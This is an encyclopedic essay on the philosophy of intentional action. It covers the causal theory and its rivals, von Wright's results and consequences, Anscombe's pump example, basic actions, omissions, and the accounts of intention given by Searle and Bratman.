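# Intentional Action: Intentions, Purposes, and Weak and Strong Success

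## What makes something an action

Intentional action is doing something and meaning to do it, as when people go to the store, make a phone call or knit a sweater. It is a central subject of the philosophy of action, which studies how the things an agent does differ from the things that merely happen to it. Other fields also rely on the concept. In ethics, for example, the doctrine of double effect treats harm that someone intends differently from harm they only foresee.

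On one account, an intentional action is an intended change in the world. The agent represents what it is doing, the change this will make, and usually some further effect that it wants. While acting, it compares what happens with what it represented. The action succeeds weakly if the agent makes the change it intended, and strongly if the wanted effects also follow. The account does not restrict intentional action to human beings, but philosophers disagree about whether animals, robots or software systems meet its conditions.

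### Actions and happenings

In a broad sense, almost everything acts on something, as a fire acts on the log it burns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out that ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a narrower sense. A tradition going back at least to Plato and Aristotle distinguishes intentional human actions from what other animals do.

The verb "to do" does not separate actions from things that merely happen to a person. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* observes that a person who coughs, blushes or thrashes in a seizure has done something in a minimal sense, though she is usually passive throughout. The knee-jerk reflex is a clear example of such passivity. When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's knee, the lower leg jerks forward. The patient could make much the same movement on purpose, and only then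 would she have kicked.

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the problem its best-known form in 1953. When a person raises her arm, her arm goes up. Wittgenstein asked what remains if we subtract the fact that her arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. It seems that something should remain, because her arm can also go up when someone tickles her in her sleep.

Many philosophers look for an extra ingredient that turns a movement into an action. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume thought it was a desire or an act of will that causes the movement, and a modern version of their view says it is an intention. Others, including Elizabeth Anscombe and Candace Vogler, doubt that action can be explained in terms of simpler components. An account of intentional action need not settle all of this dispute. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) notes, one may take for granted that a person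 is raising her arm and ask only what more it takes for her to raise it intentionally, a more modest question than Wittgenstein's.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that intention cannot be what makes something an action, because creatures without intentions also act. When a spider walks across a table, it directly controls the movements of its legs, and those movements serve to take it from one place to another. If a child held the spider and moved its legs, the spider would not be walking. *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* starts from the premise that the contrast between actions and mere happenings is the same in spiders' lives as in human lives. Since spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, the argument goes, intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders, and therefore it cannot explain it in people either.

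The premise most open to doubt is that the contrast is the same in both cases. Human behaviour comes at several levels. Someone's fingers may move idly, without her noticing, to let go of a candy wrapper, and the earlier *Action* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this with the spider's walk as activity that has a goal. The entry places intentional action above this level, and the autonomous action of self-conscious agents above that. One can therefore grant that the spider acts and still hold that intentional action is a special kind of action that requires an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a similar option for theories that explain agency by mental states, which can cover one central kind of agency and leave room for more basic kinds. However, Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from human intentional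 action find it difficult to give a positive account of anything simpler.

An action is something an agent does rather than something that happens to it. An action is intentional when an intention guides it. Frankfurt's spider acts in this sense, but whether it acts intentionally depends on what an intention is and whether a spider can have one.

### Opening a window

Suppose a person opens a window to cool a room. She takes hold of the handle and pushes, the window swings open, and after a while the room cools.

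Her *doing* is what she produces directly, the movement of her arm and hand. (In a robot or a software system, the doing would be an output such as a command.) The *result* is the change that must occur for her action to count as an action of its kind. If the window does not end up open, she has not opened it, however hard she pushed. The cooling of the room is a *consequence*, a further effect that the result causes. She would still have opened the window if the air outside had been just as warm. This distinction between results and consequences goes back to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright.

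Her *intention* is her representation of the doing and the result, and it guides her arm as she pushes. Her *purpose* is her representation of the consequence she wants, a cooler room.

Everyday English is looser than this, and most people would say that she opened the window with the intention of cooling the room. Philosophers also use "intention" in several ways. The *Intention* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three: an intention for the future, the further intention with which someone acts, and the intentional action itself. Her further intention in opening the window is roughly what "purpose" means above. An intention for the future would be her plan, at breakfast, to open the window at noon. The intention that guides her arm exists while she acts, and she may form it without any earlier plan, as people do when they wave to a friend.

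### Representation and direction of fit

A representation is something that is about something else. A map, for instance, represents a town. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of a thought about a piano. Many kinds of mental states are about something in this way. A desire that a mosquito fly away is about the mosquito and its possible departure.

Philosophers call this feature "intentionality", which is often confused with doing things intentionally, though the two have no special connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intentionality warns against this confusion. A memory of last summer and the belief that it is raining both have intentionality, but a person does not act merely by remembering or believing. John Searle capitalized the broader term to keep the two apart. Kissine (2007), discussing Searle's view, explains that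 everything intentional in the sense that applies to actions is also Intentional, but not the other way round.

Many representations set a condition that the world may or may not meet. A review of Searle's book *Intentionality* explains that, in his theory, the content of a mental state determines its "conditions of satisfaction". For example, a person's belief about a window is true or false depending on the state of the window. Her intention to open the window sets a different kind of condition. It is fulfilled if she carries it out and unfulfilled if the window stays shut.

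Beliefs and intentions differ in what should change when they don't match the world. Anscombe illustrated this in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket if it doesn't match his. The two lists might contain exactly the same words. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit" (Thompson 1998, *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book). A belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit and an intention has a world-to-mind one. So if the person at the window believes it is open and then sees that it is shut, she should give up the belief. If she intends to open it and it sticks, she should push harder.

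Philosophers disagree about where the fault lies when an intention goes unfulfilled. According to Kissine, Searle's view places the "responsibility" on the world, which failed to fit the subject's mind. Anscombe placed the mistake in the performance. Both descriptions suit some cases. If someone can't open a window because damp has swollen the frame, the fault is in the world, but if she turns the handle the wrong way, the fault is in what she did.

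Direction of fit alone does not pick out intentions, because desires, wishes and hopes also have the world-to-mind direction, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* notes. A person can want clean teeth for months, and know that only a dentist can clean them, without ever intending to go. Some philosophers also object to the notion itself. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject attempts to use it to explain the difference between belief and desire. The window example needs only the weaker claim that when the window does not match the intention, a person who still has the intention works on the window.

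### The causal theory and its rivals

According to the standard causal theory, a bodily movement is an intentional action if mental states that make sense of it from the agent's point of view, such as her desires, beliefs and intentions, cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes deviant causal chains, in which a mental state causes what it represents, but through a freak sequence of events.

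Donald Davidson gave the theory its modern form in 1963, and his main argument for it still shapes the debate. A person often has several reasons for doing something but acts on only one of them. The person at the window might also want to hear a band playing in the street, and know that opening the window would help, yet open it only for the cool air. Both reasons would justify opening it, and Davidson explains why she acts on only one of them by saying that only that one caused her to act. The *Action* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "Davidson's Challenge" for the demand that non-causal theories explain this in some other way.

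Anscombe held that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Asked why she is moving her arm, a person might say that she is opening the window, and asked why she is opening the window, she might say that she wants to cool the room. Her answers run from means to ends, the reverse of the order in which she would work out what to do. If she replied instead that she had no idea she was opening a window, the question would not apply, and she would not be opening it intentionally. Anscombe concluded that an agent has practical knowledge of what she is doing, which she does not get by watching herself. Because this knowledge makes the action the kind of action it is, Anscombe did not treat the knowledge as a separate event that precedes and causes the bodily movement.

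Teleological accounts, defended by George Wilson, G. F. Schueler and Scott Sehon, explain an action by its end. On their view, "she opened the window to cool the room" is a complete explanation and needs no translation into a statement about earlier mental causes. Their defenders can answer Davidson by asking what the agent would have done in other circumstances. She would have opened the window even if there had been no band, but not if the air outside had been hotter than the air inside, so cooling the room was her reason. A causal theorist will ask what makes those statements true. Teleological theorists reply that the action's goal-directed structure does, with no underlying causal relation. They have more trouble with idle actions, which a person does intentionally but for no further end, and with plans that nobody has begun to carry out.

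Frankfurt proposed a different test, which is whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening, whatever caused it. In his example, a driver whose car is coasting downhill may be content with its speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the car moves under her guidance because she is ready and able to intervene. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, takes this as a reason to abandon the causal theory, though he allows that intentions may play some causal role in action. Many causal theorists have instead added guidance to the theory, so that the intention must sustain and guide the movement as well as start it. The account of intentional action as an intended change in the world is close to theirs, since it also holds that the intention guides what the agent does.

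To operate a lever, a person has to reach for it, grasp it and move it, and these movements overlap and depend on one another in ways she never thinks about. Psychologists attribute this coordination to motor representations, which represent small-scale movements and their effects. *Motor Representation and The Problem of Action* presents the objection that one could define actions by their causal relation to motor representations just as well as by their relation to intentions, and that no one has published an explicit argument for preferring intentions. A possible reply, more convincing for people than for spiders, is that we act for reasons and that intentions connect our movements with those reasons.

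### Basic action

The person cools the room by opening the window, and she opens the window by moving her arm. She does not seem to move her arm by doing anything else. Philosophers call this a basic action, and the usual argument that there must be basic actions is a regress argument. If a person had to do a second thing to do the first, a third to do the second, and so on without end, she could never begin. Arthur Danto wrote that the start of the action would be "logically out of reach".

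Whether an action is basic depends on the occasion. Raising an arm is usually basic, but *Action and Aberration* describes someone who lifts her left arm with her right, and so raises the left arm by doing something else. If her left arm is paralysed, its movement is merely an effect of what she does with her right arm, much as a bulb's lighting up is an effect of her flipping the switch.

Philosophers have disagreed about which actions are basic. Some think basic actions are simple bodily movements. Others think a practised action such as tying one's shoes can be basic. Still others think only trying is basic, since a person whose finger is suddenly paralysed can still try to move it. Part of the disagreement comes from different senses of "basic". A baseball pitcher may be unable to make the exact hand movement of her pitch except by pitching, so pitching is basic in terms of her know-how.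 But she still pitches by moving her hand, and in that sense the pitch is not basic.

Michael Thompson has challenged the idea that there are basic actions in the sense that concerns means. Suppose someone intentionally pushes a stone from one point to another. She also intentionally pushes it to the halfway point, before that to the quarter point, and so on. She does each of these by doing something smaller, so none of them is basic in this sense. The same goes for almost any action that takes time, including the push on the window.

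However, pushing the window through its first inch is part of pushing it open, and is not obviously a means to it in the way that opening the window is a means to cooling the room. If parts of a movement are not separate means to it, the regress does not start, and what the person does can be the whole movement of her arm, from the moment she reaches for the handle until she lets go.

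## Doings, results and consequences

When the person opens the window, the result of her action is that the window is open, and a consequence is that the room cools. Von Wright separated the two because he thought they were connected to her action in quite different ways.

### Logical and causal connections

In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), von Wright describes the connection between an action and its result as logical, and the connection between an action and its consequences as causal. To open a window is to change it from shut to open. Whether this cools the room also depends on other things, such as the temperature outside.

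Someone who learns that her neighbour opened a window at noon can infer, just from what the words mean, that the window was open for at least a moment. To infer that the room cooled, she would need to know something about the weather. In everyday English, we might say that a man caught a cold "as a result of" the open window, although in von Wright's terms the cold is a consequence. Von Wright did not want to correct this usage, but he thought it unfortunate that ordinary language has no clear way to mark the distinction.

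The doing causes the result, and the result causes the consequences. Her arm's movement makes the window swing, though the same movement would have left it shut if the frame had stuck. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), von Wright warned against treating the action itself as the cause of its result. Her opening the window cannot cause the window to be open, because that action does not occur unless the window comes open.

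### Is an action a change?

Von Wright held that an action is the bringing about of a change, and that it needs an agent. When someone opens a window, the same change could have happened without anyone acting, if the wind had blown the window open. He therefore denied that an action is a kind of change, which seems to follow if intentional action is an intended change in the world.

Hyman, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, defends a similar definition and supports it with a pattern in English verbs. "The window opened" reports a change, and "she opened the window" reports that she caused it. "Close", "melt", "burn" and "turn" work the same way. When Paul melts butter in a pan, the change is the butter's melting and Paul's action is his causing it to melt. Some philosophers object that a person who moves her hand in the ordinary way does not cause it to move, whereas she would if she lifted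 it with some contraption. Hyman answers with Paul Grice's point that a remark can be misleading and still be true. For example, we would not normally say that someone who has finished his dinner began it, although he did.

Davidson took actions to be events, and more specifically bodily movements. A bodily movement is a change, so on his view an action is a change after all, but in the agent's arm rather than in the window. One of his arguments for treating actions as events concerns inference. If Donald buttered the toast in the bathroom at midnight, it follows that he buttered the toast in the bathroom, and that he buttered the toast. Davidson explained this by reading the first sentence as a list of claims about one event: it was a buttering, Donald did it, it was done to the toast, and it took place in the bathroom and at midnight. The inferences hold because each conclusion only leaves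 out some of these claims.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers think that actions are processes. Someone's buttering of the toast can speed up or slow down, and he may never finish, whereas an event that is over can no longer change speed. If a person is opening a window and lets go of the handle when the telephone rings, before the window has moved, then she was opening the window but never opened it. While an action is under way, its result has not yet happened and may never happen.

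"An intended change in the world" is therefore best read as shorthand for an agent's bringing about a change that she intends. This reading leaves open whether the bringing about is an event or a process. It fits less neatly with actions such as running. Von Wright set these aside as activities, which keep a process going and need not leave the world changed. Starting to run and stopping fit better, since each has a definite change as its result.

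### Four ways to affect a window

Von Wright distinguished four elementary types of action by whether a state of affairs holds at the start and whether it holds at the end. In his notation, *p* stands for a state, such as a window being open, and ¬*p* for its absence. *T* stands for the transition from one occasion to the next, so ¬*pTp* describes a shut window coming open. A *d* in front means that an agent does it.

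| Type of action | At the start | Without the agent | Result | If the agent does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing about, *d*(¬*pTp*) | Shut | It would stay shut | Open | She leaves it shut |
| Destroying, *d*(*pT*¬*p*) | Open | It would stay open | Shut | She leaves it open |
| Preserving, *d*(*pTp*) | Open | It would swing shut | Open | She lets it shut |
| Preventing, *d*(¬*pT*¬*p*) | Shut | It would blow open | Shut | She lets it blow open |

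What a person can do depends partly on what would happen without her. Von Wright says that if a spring pulls a door open whenever it closes, nobody can open that door, though someone can close it or hold it closed. We also cannot tell what a person did from the end state alone, because an open window may be the result of opening it or of keeping it open.

Von Wright's condition that the change must not happen "of itself" raises a difficulty about timing. Suppose someone opens a window at noon, and a gust would have blown it open a minute later. By five past twelve it would have been open anyway, yet she certainly opened it. Von Wright could reply that we should compare moments closer together. He also discusses someone who shoots at a man just as the man dies of a stroke, and says the shooter did not kill him. But if two people shoot a man at once, and either shot would have been enough,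 von Wright says that each killed him, because "of itself" refers only to natural causes and not to other agents. In such cases, what actually caused the death seems to matter more than what would have happened otherwise.

Preserving and preventing are also hard to describe as causing a change. Someone who leans on a window in a gale to keep it shut does not change its position. Hyman leaves such cases out. He does not count holding his breath, which prevents a motion in his body, as an action, though he admits that his definition is simpler than our ordinary thinking. Von Wright extends "change" to cover a state's staying as it is. His choice is better for an account of intentional action, because the person in the gale represents the window's staying shut, pushes harder when a gust comes, and fails if the window blows open. She also makes a difference compared with what would have happened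 without her.

### Omissions

The last column of the table describes what von Wright called forbearances. An agent forbears to do something if she can do it and does not. So nobody forbears to shut a window that is already shut, or to change the weather. In *The Logic of Action*, the next chapter of his book, von Wright mentions a child who has learnt to open a window but not to close it. When the window is open, this child neither closes it nor forbears to close it.

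In the weakest sense of "forbear", a person can forbear to open a window without ever thinking of opening it. In a stronger sense, she must also know that she could open it. In a still stronger sense, she must decide not to, and in the strongest, she must also be tempted to open it.

Von Wright held that forbearances have results and consequences just as other actions do. If an agent forbears to open a window, it stays shut, and as a consequence the room may stay hot. An obvious objection is that somebody else may open it. Von Wright answered that the agent then loses the opportunity to forbear. She can still forbear to stop the other person, but it is too late for her to leave the window shut.

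Philosophers have found it harder to say how not doing something can be an exercise of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a university whose staff object to budget cuts. Mary wears a protest T-shirt, Terry writes to the newspaper, and Larry stays away from the department's holiday party. All three seem to be protesting, but it is unclear what Larry did. If he went to a bar instead, one might say that going to the bar was his omission, but he could equally have protested by sleeping through the party. Randolph Clarke suggests that an intention can explain why something did not happen, much as it can explain why something did. Carolina Sartorio replies that the lack of an intention is often the best explanation. For example, someone may fail to help a friend move house because he never formed an intention to help, not because he formed an intention to stay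 away.

Suppose a person leaves a window shut so that her cat will not get out. The window's staying shut is the result, the cat's staying indoors is a consequence, and she represents both. The doing is missing, but her intention still stops her from opening the window when the room gets stuffy. Intentional omissions of this kind fit the account well enough, as actions with one part left out. Sartorio's case does not fit, because no intention guides the person who fails to help. If such omissions are intentional, as Sartorio thinks they can be, the account does not cover all intentional omissions.

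### One episode, many descriptions

The same change can be the result of one action and a consequence of another. If someone asked the person at the window what she had done, she could truthfully say that she had cooled the room. The room's cooling is then the result of what she did, because nobody can cool a room without its getting cooler. Von Wright accepted this but said that cooling the room is a different action from opening the window, even if the two involve the same movements. Cooling the room logically requires a fall in temperature, and at most causally requires an open window. Von Wright thought that whether a change is a result or a consequence depends on the agent's intention, along with other circumstances that he did not discuss.

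In a passage from *Intention* that appears in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, Anscombe considers a man who is sawing a plank. He is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and making a great deal of sawdust. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, but sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. That action is then intentional under the first description but not the second. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father with a single blow.

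Anscombe's most famous example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow, cumulative poison. The people in the house lead a great state, are exterminating the Jews, and may be planning a world war. The poisoner hopes that killing them will bring better people to power, and has explained all this to the man at the pump. As the man works, his muscles contract, the pump clicks out a rhythm, and the shadow of his arm on a rockery looks like a face from one spot.

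The man is moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is operating the pump, and so on up the list. Anscombe called this the "A–D order". Each description after the first gives his intention in doing the previous thing. At each step, a consequence of one action is the result of the next. For example, the water's reaching the cistern is a consequence of operating the pump and the result of replenishing the supply. The clicking and the shadow have no place in the order because he does not move his arm to produce them. If we asked why he was beating out a rhythm, he might say he hadn't realized he was.

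In Davidson's example, a man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions, and it is unintentional under the last. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, the natural explanation is that the man wanted to turn on the light and did not want to alert anyone.

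Joel Feinberg named the general phenomenon the accordion effect in 1965. If Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies, we can say that Peter's opening the door caused Paul's death, or simply that Peter killed him. Like an accordion, the description of what Peter did can shrink to opening the door or stretch to include the death. The death is the result of "killing Paul", but that does not mean Peter intended it.

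Feinberg thought the accordion effect applies only where there is a suitable verb. A driver who runs a red light and causes an accident has not "accidented" anyone, and causing a person to move his finger is not the same as moving his finger. Michael Bratman found this dependence on vocabulary artificial, and contrasted Feinberg's view with Davidson's simpler principle that agents cause whatever their actions cause. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, suggests that Feinberg instead started from sentences such as "Peter killed Paul" and wanted to show that they contain a hidden claim about causation, and so ascribe responsibility. A sentence that already contains the word "caused" makes that claim explicitly. If Fockner is right, a missing verb limits how we can report what an agent did, not what the agent can cause.

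### One action or several?

Anscombe argued that the man at the pump did one thing rather than four, because in the circumstances moving his arm up and down is operating the pump, replenishing the supply and poisoning the household. Davidson agreed about such cases, and concluded that all we ever do is move our bodies, while "the rest is up to nature". Alvin Goldman thought there were several actions, since moving an arm and poisoning someone are different properties, and an action that has one is not the same as an action that has the other. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, uses Irving Thalberg's terms "unifiers" and "multipliers" for the two sides, and defends the unifiers.

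How we count actions can matter outside philosophy. Monroe Beardsley read about a woman in New Jersey who shot her boyfriend outside a bar. She received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon, and seven more for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the two possession offenses could each be a crime deserving its own punishment if they were not distinct actions.

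Goldman's case rests partly on the word "by". We can say that the man in Davidson's example turned the light on by flipping a switch. We cannot reverse this and say that he flipped the switch by turning the light on, and it makes no sense to say that he did either thing by doing that very thing. If the flipping and the turning on were the same action, it is hard to see how they could be related in only one direction. Causes raise a similar problem. When someone shoots a man dead, the shooter's pulling the trigger causes the gun to fire, but it sounds wrong to say that the shooter's killing the man causes the gun to fire. This is especially awkward for Davidson, because he held that events are identical exactly when they have the same causes and the same effects.

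The multipliers' best argument is probably about timing. Anscombe's poison works slowly, so suppose the man pumps in March and the inhabitants die in June. If his killing them is the same event as his moving his arm, then he killed them in March, three months before they died. Davidson raised the problem himself, asking whether Odysseus killed Antinous when he shot the arrow or when Antinous died. In the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he still thought his original answer better than the radical alternatives, but he abandons it for another in a later essay in the same book.

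Unifiers can reply that a true statement may sound absurd because it uses a description that came to fit only later. Saying that someone married his widow sounds absurd, but he did marry the woman who later became his widow. Similarly, the man's movements in March became a killing only when the inhabitants died. Unifiers can also say that "by" marks which description gives the means and which gives the end. Neither reply is conclusive, since philosophers still disagree about how sentences about causes and times work.

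The multipliers also face a problem, because they cannot easily limit how many actions they count. If the man pumps at noon while smiling, then pumping, pumping at noon and pumping while smiling are three different properties, so on Goldman's view he does at least three pumpings. Anscombe compared this to counting the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* as two people, when both were Dickens. It also seems natural to say that once the man has moved his arm, he needs to do nothing more to poison anyone. These considerations favour the unifiers, though some philosophers take a middle position and count fewer actions than Goldman but more than Davidson.

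Unifiers and multipliers can both distinguish results from consequences, because on either view the window's being open and the room's cooling are different changes. Even Davidson, a unifier, says that a bullet's piercing a victim is a different event from the pulling of the trigger, because the piercing began slightly later. Unifiers can say that an intention fits an action under one of its descriptions, while multipliers can say that it fits one of several actions.

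### Where the intention ends

The moving line between results and consequences is a bigger problem for the division between intention and purpose. The intention represents the doing and the result, and the purpose represents the wanted consequences. Suppose a person gets the window open but the room stays hot. One observer says she opened the window, and concludes that she did what she intended. Another says she was trying to cool the room, and concludes that she didn't do what she intended. If the division depends on which description an observer chooses, we learn nothing about her from it.

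A natural reply is that her plan fixes the relevant description. She planned to open the window and let the air cool the room, so the window's being open is the result, and the cooling is a consequence that she wants. But this may be circular, because the intention would identify the result and the result would identify the intention. Anscombe's order does not solve the problem by itself. It runs from moving the arm to opening the window to cooling the room, but it does not determine where in that series the intention ends and the purpose begins.

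One way out of the circle is to look at what the person would do at each point. She pushes until the window is open, then lets go and sits down. If it sticks, she pushes harder. If it opens and the room stays hot, she leaves the window and looks for a fan. Someone else might stand beside the window with a thermometer and adjust the window until the room reached 20 degrees. For him the room's temperature is the result, and the position of the window is a means to it. The two people have different plans, even though they might begin with the same movement and an observer might describe them in the same words.

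A variation on the pump example is less clear. Anscombe imagines that the man knows about the poison but says, "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping." She held that this answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, and so does not make the poisoning intentional. The man's plan seems to support her view. If the household switched to bottled water, the conspirator would look for another way to kill them, while this man would go on pumping and collect his wages. He foresees the deaths, but he neither intends them as a result nor wants them as a consequence.

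The pumper's plan settles which change is the result of his action, but not how much of what he knows about that change belongs to his intention. He pumps until the cistern is full, so its being full is the result. But he also knows that the water is poisoned, and his movements don't show whether he intends to fill the cistern with poisoned water or only to fill it, since he would make the same movements and stop at the same level either way. Nor can we simply take his word for it, because he has an obvious motive for describing his plan narrowly. A man who saws a plank he knows is Smith's can hardly claim that he sawed Smith's plank unintentionally, and the same seems true of a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water.

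## Intentions as representations of what one is doing

An intention represents a doing and its result, and guides the doing. The person at the window might imagine opening it, or predict that she will give in and open it by noon. Those states also represent the movement and the open window, but they are not intentions because they do not guide her arm. Guiding a movement is not enough either, since a rail guides a train without representing anything.

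The person at the window need not represent her movement in much detail. People who tie their shoelaces usually cannot say how their fingers move, and most could not make the same movements without the laces. Davidson thought that they still know what their fingers are doing under a trivial description, namely that they are moving them in the way needed to tie the laces. Similarly, the person at the window may represent her push only as whatever push will open it.

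The definition also helps to explain why we intend to *do* things. A person can wish for rain, but she cannot intend it to rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests how philosophers who think of intentions as mental states could explain this. If an intention is a representation suited to guide what it represents, then its object must be something that can be guided towards completion, which is true of a person's arm movements but not of the weather.

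### Before, during and after

In *Some Remarks on Intention in Action*, McDowell (2011) describes someone who stands on a kerb and intends to cross the street when the light turns green. While she waits, she has an intention for the future. Once she steps off the kerb, she has an intention she is carrying out, which philosophers call an intention in action. If all goes well and she reaches the other side, she has crossed the street intentionally.

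These can occur separately. If she changes her mind on the kerb, she had an intention for the future but never acted on it. A person can also do what she intended without doing it intentionally. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone intends to skip breakfast but then skips it because he forgets about it, so his intention had nothing to do with his skipping it.

### Searle's theory

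John Searle dealt with such cases by building a causal condition into the content of intentions. In his theory, an intention has conditions of satisfaction, and one of them is that the intention itself brings about what it represents. Course notes on his book, the University of Western Ontario's *Searle Ch. 2 The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, give the example of a "prior intention", his term for an intention for the future. A prior intention to raise one's arm has this content:

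*that I raise my arm, and that this prior intention causes me to raise it.*

On this theory, the man who forgot about breakfast did not satisfy his intention, because it did not cause him to skip the meal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that he did fulfil it, though not by acting intentionally. Searle made the causal condition part of what the agent represents. One can instead make it a condition for acting intentionally, which the agent need not represent. The definition at the start of this section takes this second approach, since it requires that an intention guide the doing but not that the intention represent itself as guiding it.

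As McDowell explains the theory, prior intentions and intentions in action have different objects. The woman on the kerb has a prior intention to cross the street. When the light turns green, this intention starts to generate intentions in action, whose objects are only the leg movements she needs to make. Her action consists of these intentions in action and the movements they cause. When someone acts on the spur of the moment, the prior intention is missing but the rest of the structure is the same.

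Brian O'Shaughnessy objected that a person who is halfway across the street still intends something in the future, which is to walk the rest of the way. Searle accepted this and replied that the shrinking remainder of her prior intention keeps generating intentions in action as she walks. McDowell thinks a simpler account is enough, on which she has a single intention, to cross the street, which she forms on the kerb and keeps until she gets across. As she walks, less of the crossing lies ahead of her. To have such an intention, she must keep track of time to know when to start, and of her progress to know what remains. The same is true of longer projects. Someone who is baking a cake and has beaten the eggs must now fold in the flour.

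McDowell's account fits the window example better. Suppose the handle comes off in the person's hand as she pushes. Her arm moves as she meant it to, so an intention only to move her arm would be fulfilled. But the window is still shut, so she has not done what she was intending to do as she pushed. Her intention while acting must therefore represent the result as well as what she is doing.

### Animals and infants

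The content Searle attributes to intentions seems too complicated for many creatures that appear to act intentionally. His theory implies that an infant reaching for a rattle represents her own intention as causing her arm to move, but she presumably has no concept of an intention or a cause.

Searle can reply by comparing intention with perception. According to the University of Western Ontario notes, he held that visual experiences have a similar structure. If someone seems to see a cat on a mat, her experience is satisfied only if the cat's being on the mat causes that very experience. Kittens can see cats on mats, and they surely do not think about their own experiences. So a state can have such a causal condition even if the creature in that state cannot think about the condition.

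This reply shows that the theory does not require infants to have sophisticated thoughts. However, it also makes it less clear why we should count the causal condition as part of what the infant represents, rather than something philosophers add when they describe her. In *The Content of Intentions*, Pacherie (2000) credits Searle's distinction between the two kinds of intention with solving several problems for causal theories of action. But she argues that it leaves the content of each kind unspecified, and she uses the neuroscience of action to help specify it.

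If we leave the causal condition out of the content, the infant needs to represent only her reaching and the rattle's being in her hand. Some philosophers would deny that she can do even this. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, desires and intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, others attribute representations to an animal when those representations best explain its behaviour. It can be hard to tell whether they do, because a simple drive sometimes explains the behaviour equally well. Seebaß, Schmitz and Gollwitzer point out in *Introduction* that we have to rely on behaviour when we attribute intentions to infants, but that it does not follow that these intentions are only dispositions to behave.

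Charles (1989), in *Intention*, says that common sense takes a middle position, on which very young children and some animals have beliefs and desires and act intentionally but lack intentions. This is plausible if an intention is a settled plan, but less so if it is whatever representation guides the action. If someone moves the rattle and the infant redirects her reach, something is guiding her arm towards it, and that could reasonably be a representation of the rattle in her hand.

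### Davidson's reduction, and why he gave it up

In 1963, Davidson thought that a theory of action could do without intentions as separate mental states. He explained intentional actions by "primary reasons", which consist of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, such as a desire or a sense of duty, and a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, when James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, his desire to please her and his belief that going to church will please her cause him to go. Davidson held that the phrase "the intention with which James went to church" only helps us describe his churchgoing more fully and names nothing, though it sounds like the name of something in James's mind. The theory was attractive because it needed no mysterious acts of will.

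By 1978 Davidson had found a problem with this view. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it. Since there is no action to describe more fully, the intention must be a state the person is in. And if people are in such a state before they act, it would be strange if they left it when they started. Davidson gave the example of writing the word "action". As he writes the "a", he intends to write the rest of the word, and his attitude towards the remaining letters seems the same as it was just before he began.

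Davidson then asked what kind of state an intention is. It cannot simply be a desire, because a person may want to eat a piece of candy for its sweetness but also want to avoid it because it is poisonous. According to Davidson, each desire corresponds to a judgement that eating the candy is good or bad *in so far as* it has a certain feature, while an intention is an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable, given what the agent believes about the future.

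Michael Bratman objected that people often have to choose between options they think equally good. Suppose the room has two identical windows, and the person knows that she has time to open only one. If intending to open the left window means judging unconditionally that it is the better choice, she cannot intend to open it, because she thinks the right one is just as good. If it means judging unconditionally only that no other choice is better, she can judge the same of the right window, and would then count as intending to open both, even though she knows she has time for only one.

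People also seem to act against their own judgement, as when a smoker concludes that he ought to quit but decides to keep smoking. Davidson argued that the smoker judges only that quitting is better in light of certain considerations, not that it is better without qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this argument has convinced few philosophers.

### Intentions as plans

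When the person picks the left window, she settles which one to open. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues that intentions are states of mind that we cannot reduce to desires and beliefs, because they have a special role in planning. They commit us to doing something, often well in advance, so that we can coordinate our actions over time and with other people.

One sign of this commitment is that we do not usually reopen a question once we have formed an intention. Another is that an intention rules out options that conflict with it. Bratman points out that he can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, even though he knows he cannot do both. But it would be irrational for him to *intend* to do both, so while he intends to finish the paper, playing basketball is not an option.

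Intentions also lead us to look for ways to carry them out. If Bratman intends to be at the track by nine to run a marathon, he will think about how to get there by then. He also expects the race to wear down his sneakers, but he will not look for ways to wear them down, which is a sign that he does not intend to.

Bratman calls a person's intentions "strongly consistent" if she could carry them all out while all her beliefs were true. He argues that rational intentions should normally meet this standard, because plans that conflict with one another or with the planner's beliefs are no use for coordination.

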